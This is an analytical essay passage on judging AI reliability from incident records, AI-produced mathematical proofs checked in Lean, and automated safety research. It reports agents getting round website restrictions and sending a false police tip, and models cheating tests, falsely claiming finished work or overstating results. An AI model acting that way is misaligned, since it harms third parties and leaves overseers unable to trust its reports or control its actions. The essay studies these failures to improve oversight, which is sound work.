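In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal. In most of the cases, the model met a restriction and found a way around it instead of stopping. Such a restriction is a fairly clear instruction, so persistence explains these cases better than vague instructions do.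 A model trained to finish tasks may treat any barrier as a problem to solve, which is useful when the barrier is a bug but harmful when it is deliberate.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. That should prevent similar harm during testing, but the evaluations will also include fewer of the situations in which the models misbehaved. Waymo's record similarly contains fewer miles in storms because its cars stay parked during them.

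### Incident counts and failure rates

A count of such incidents can't show whether agents are dangerous or safe without the number of times agents could have caused one. The four break-ins would be a rate of 0.4% if they came from 1,000 tests, but 0.0004% if they came from a million. Tesla's monthly crash totals have the same problem when nobody reports the mileage.

The count may also be too low, since any count omits incidents that nobody has noticed yet. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the false police tip, a delay the police called unacceptable. A company that searches its logs carefully will also appear to have a worse record than one that doesn't.

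Even a correct overall rate would need reweighting before it applied to a different mix of jobs. Reweighting requires knowing how often a dangerous situation arises and how often the agent fails once it does.

Suppose one agent has a chance to damage a live system in one job out of 10,000 and does so half the time. Another has such a chance in half of its jobs and causes damage in one out of 10,000 of those. Both cause damage in one job out of 20,000. If their owners moved both to work in which every job gave them that chance, the first agent would cause damage in half of its jobs and the second in one out of 10,000.

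Incident reports rarely give either quantity. Replaying an incident many times, as the UK institute did, measures the second for that situation. To estimate the first, companies would have to record how often their agents come close to something they could break, including the times when nothing happens.

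## AI in research: proofs, measurable experiments and open questions

Many of the failures in earlier cases involved tasks that were both novel and hard to specify. Waymo's cars, for example, encountered cone layouts that were new to them and that nobody could have listed in advance. Such cases can't show which feature causes the trouble, but research helps to separate the two. A proof of a famous conjecture is about as novel as work can be, yet a computer can check every step. Nobody has a test for whether a research proposal deserves a year's work, even when its subject is familiar.

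### Three famous problems

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. Mathematicians can estimate how many primes there are below any number x with a formula, and its error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. Riemann proposed that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line, which would keep the error to roughly the square root of x.

AI went from failing at this problem to solving it within four months. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt by Claude that still improved a known bound on the share of zeros that lie on the line. In October, an OpenAI model proved that no zeros lie beyond a certain distance from the line. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer explain in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that this limits the error to roughly x^(7/8). For the primes below 10²⁴, the error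 could then be about 10²¹, whereas the full hypothesis allows only about 10¹². In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with Claude.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians did not know whether the equations can ever predict that a smoothly moving fluid will reach infinite speed, which Scientific American notes is impossible in nature. OpenAI proved in September that they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. In November, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove the same without any outside force. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they computed an approximate solution that repeats itself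 at different scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

The invariant subspace problem asked whether every transformation of a certain kind, acting on a space with infinitely many dimensions, must map some smaller part of that space into itself. For example, when a globe spins, its axis stays where it is, so the axis is an "invariant subspace" of the rotation. In December, an internal Anthropic model constructed a transformation of this kind that doesn't have one, with a five-page proof. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the proof, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to the article *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* from Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

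No training data contained these solutions, so novelty alone doesn't prevent machines from succeeding. But the activity was familiar, because mathematicians have published an enormous number of proofs that a model can learn from. The Riemann proof also uses a great deal of existing number theory.

The proofs also differ in how much human help they involved. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together.

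### Checking a proof that nobody has read

Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. He didn't publish it as an ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Volunteers checked the code within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they answered four questions:

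1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same result.
3. Does it prove that statement and not a similar one? Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
4. Is the proof valid? Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

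The fourth check also guarded against a flaw in Lean itself. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. The volunteers ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original couldn't have interfered.

Only the first question needs human judgement, and it concerns a short statement. For OpenAI's October result on the zeta function, the written proof is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is only nine lines. An expert can check that those nine lines express the intended claim without understanding the proof.

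A proof checker verifies only what someone has put into formal language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the written proof published with it. This is no reason to doubt the theorem, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on the written one. But a mathematician who learns the method from the written version is relying on an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

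### One success in 1,000 attempts

A checker can turn a very unreliable system into a source of reliable results. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 proofs and only one is right. If a checker accepts that proof and rejects the 999 wrong ones, every accepted result is right.

Checkers that make occasional mistakes fall between these extremes. If they always accept a correct answer, then:

share of accepted results that are right = s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × w)

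Here s is the share of attempts that are right and w is the chance that the checker accepts a wrong one. With s at one in 1,000, the formula gives:

| Wrong attempts that the checker accepts | Accepted results that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| All (no checker) | 0.1% |

In every row, the AI is right in one attempt in 1,000. At that rate, even if a reviewer catches 99% of wrong answers, about ten of the eleven results the reviewer accepts would be wrong. A record of accepted results therefore depends as much on the checker as on the AI, and it is a poor guide to work that has no checker.

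The method also works only if failed attempts are harmless. A wrong proof uses some computing time, so a company can discard 999 of them to get one that is right. If each wrong attempt could delete a live database, one success in 1,000 would be a disaster even with a perfect checker, because the damage would happen before the check. Mathematics therefore gives very little support to premise 4 of the argument from past automation, that future failures will be about as harmful as past ones.

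### Counting the problems that AI didn't solve

AI companies announce the problems their models solve but seldom say how many others the models tried. Readers who see only the successes can't work out a success rate, so they tend to overestimate it. In September 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026), a poster on the social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get ten solutions. The rumour is unconfirmed. If it is true, the success rate was about 2%, though this would not make the ten solutions any less correct.

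AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that a company releasing many results should also say how many comparable problems its models failed to solve and how it chose the problems. AGMAI is an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study whose survey of mathematicians received over 600 replies.

OpenAI partly followed this advice a week later. With *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it released papers on 372 open problems and statistics on how many it had attempted. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts the number attempted at about 4,000, so the papers cover about 9% of them. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems attempted.

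Even a published success rate depends on who chose the problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a 45% success rate. The later problems may have been harder, in which case neither the earlier rate nor the later one is the model's success rate at mathematics in general.

Leaving out failures also makes the successes look cheaper. OpenAI says that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If the unsolved problems took as long, each result really cost:

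4,000 × 3 hours ÷ 372 ≈ 32 hours

That would still be remarkably cheap for an open problem, but it is more than ten times the advertised figure.

The October results were released before they had been fully checked. At the time, 42% of them came with a complete Lean proof, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues describe such repairs as normal in advanced mathematics. The low number of withdrawals is encouraging, but it reflects only the errors found by then.

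### Experiments with a score

Most science has no equivalent of Lean, but many experiments produce a number that a researcher can try to improve. An AI agent can propose a change, run the experiment, read the score and try again, much as a coding agent does with a program's tests.

This has already worked in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models. The failures included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

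The result is strong evidence that agents can now do useful safety research when someone else has defined the failure and how to measure it, but weaker evidence about larger models or failures nobody has defined yet. A method could lower a deception score without making a model more honest, for instance by teaching it to avoid only the kinds of lie the test detects.

Picking the best of many methods can also mislead, because the winner may only have been lucky. Suppose 100 methods all leave a model with a true failure rate of 20%, and an agent tests each method on 100 questions. The luckiest method will typically show a failure rate of about 11%, although it is no better than the others. Testing it again on new questions, if they are available, exposes the mistake.

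A clear score doesn't guarantee success. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a way of training AI. For comparison, it used a recent method that people had invented and that the models hadn't seen. Epoch measured how much of the human method's improvement each model achieved:

share of the gain = improvement from the model's method ÷ improvement from the human method

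OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, the models would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2, respectively.

Both write-ups overstated what the models had achieved. Epoch's measurements showed this, but someone who read only the write-ups would have judged the models much too favorably.

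The test sets a high standard, because Epoch compared the models with a human success. Many researchers look for better training methods and don't find one, so a typical researcher with the same budget might also have fallen far short. The test also covered only one task. Two newer models did better without fully solving it, but they already knew of the human method, so their results can't show whether newer models have become better at inventing methods or were helped by knowing the answer. SWE-bench Verified had the same problem.

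### Research questions without an agreed test

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering. The human researchers then judged the results and rejected both.

Using unpublished work was a good choice, because the agents couldn't have memorised the answers. But two failures in two attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 78%, by the same calculation that gives the 3/n rule. The judges also knew their own approach to the questions, which may have made them less open to a different one. Which parts of the work the agents could do is more informative than the number of failures. They could make the experiments run, which has a clear test, but fell short on the part that experts had to judge.

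*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests such judgement directly. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and experts labelled the better proposal in each pair. Guessing would match half of the labels. The best model matched 60%, and human experts matched an estimated 77%.

With only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 70%. It may be barely better than guessing and is probably worse than the experts.

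It is fair to object that the labels are opinions, since nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which were better. If experts match the labels only 77% of the time, some of the labels are presumably wrong. A small calculation suggests how much this matters. Suppose that each label comes from one expert, that all experts are equally accurate, and that they make mistakes independently. If a is the chance that an expert is right, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

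a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77, so a ≈ 0.87

A model with perfect judgement would then match 87% of the labels, and one that matches 60% would be right only about 64% of the time, which is better than chance. On these assumptions, wrong labels explain very little of the gap. They could explain more if the experts share a bias, because a model without that bias would have correct answers marked wrong.

Newer models haven't closed the gap. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored close to chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. The scores are too noisy to show that judgement is getting worse, but models showed no sign of getting better at choosing between research proposals while AI was solving some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Anyone who predicted good research judgement from the mathematical record would have been badly wrong. This fits Acemoglu's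 distinction between easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks, since a proof gives a model a clear signal to learn from and a research proposal may not give one for years.

### Errors where reviewers don't look

Poor judgement would matter less if human reviewers caught the resulting mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that reviewers will often miss them in AI safety research. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps researchers decide whether the next is safe. The paper warns that the agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone.

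The argument concerns "fuzzy" tasks, roughly those that are hard to specify, not "crisp" tasks such as proofs. People can easily judge the results of some fuzzy tasks, but their judgement is systematically wrong on the dangerous ones.

Safety research has important tasks of this kind. Researchers can't put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they measure substitutes, such as its honesty in tests, and have to judge how well these predict what it would do. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence. Suppose ten studies each indicate that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all be misleading if it were, that chance is at least 5%. AI agents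 with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions.

Developers train AI models partly on human approval, so a model learns to avoid errors that people notice but gets no such signal about errors they overlook. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, and that training reduces each kind by the share that reviewers catch. Training would then leave 10% of the obvious errors and 90% of the subtle ones.

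| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors that reviewers catch | Errors that reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After training | 5 | 45 | 9 | 41 |

The number of errors reviewers catch falls by 82%, but the number they miss falls by only 18%. The research has improved, so training on approval isn't harmful in itself here. The danger is that a company sees so few errors that it relaxes its checks or trusts the agents with more. The record of caught errors would then overstate reliability, much as a safety record does when it leaves out near misses.

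Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes that are unlike people's and that reviewers aren't used to looking for. An agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Some arguments may eventually be too difficult for any human to follow.

Their evidence from current models is more limited. When coding tasks were impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Models therefore sometimes present failure as success, but people detected the behaviour in these cases. Bowkis and colleagues predict that errors will become harder to catch, but they accept that many current ones are relatively easy to catch.

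### Human errors and better checks

Human research also contains undetected errors, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. They give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. In TASTE, human experts would be expected to disagree with about a quarter of the labels. AI should therefore be compared with human researchers on the same questions, as medical AI was with doctors. But physicists could correct their mistake through further experiments without putting anyone at risk, whereas a company that wrongly concludes that a dangerous AI is safe may release it before anyone finds the error.

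AI may also make human reviewers better. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people using different AI models had contacted Vakil about problems in it. This was an impressive demonstration of AI as a reviewer, but on a crisp task. On fuzzy tasks, an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI it reviews, as Anthropic suspects happened when one copy of Claude supervised another in its shop.

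Optimists can also point out that questions that once needed expert judgement sometimes become checkable. No group of mathematicians could have refereed a proof of more than 250,000 pages without Lean. Chen and colleagues could automate research on deception because someone had devised a way to score deception, and other parts of safety research may become measurable too. This is probably the best reason to expect AI to become reliable at more of the remaining research tasks.

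People still have to decide whether a new score measures the right thing. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis states, even though no one has proved it. There is no comparable statement of what it means for a powerful AI to be safe, so research could give a precise answer to the wrong question.

The disagreement about hidden errors is easier to settle. Researchers could plant known errors of different kinds in AI-written and human-written studies, then count how many of them reviewers find in each group. This would also show how many they miss, which a tally of caught errors cannot.
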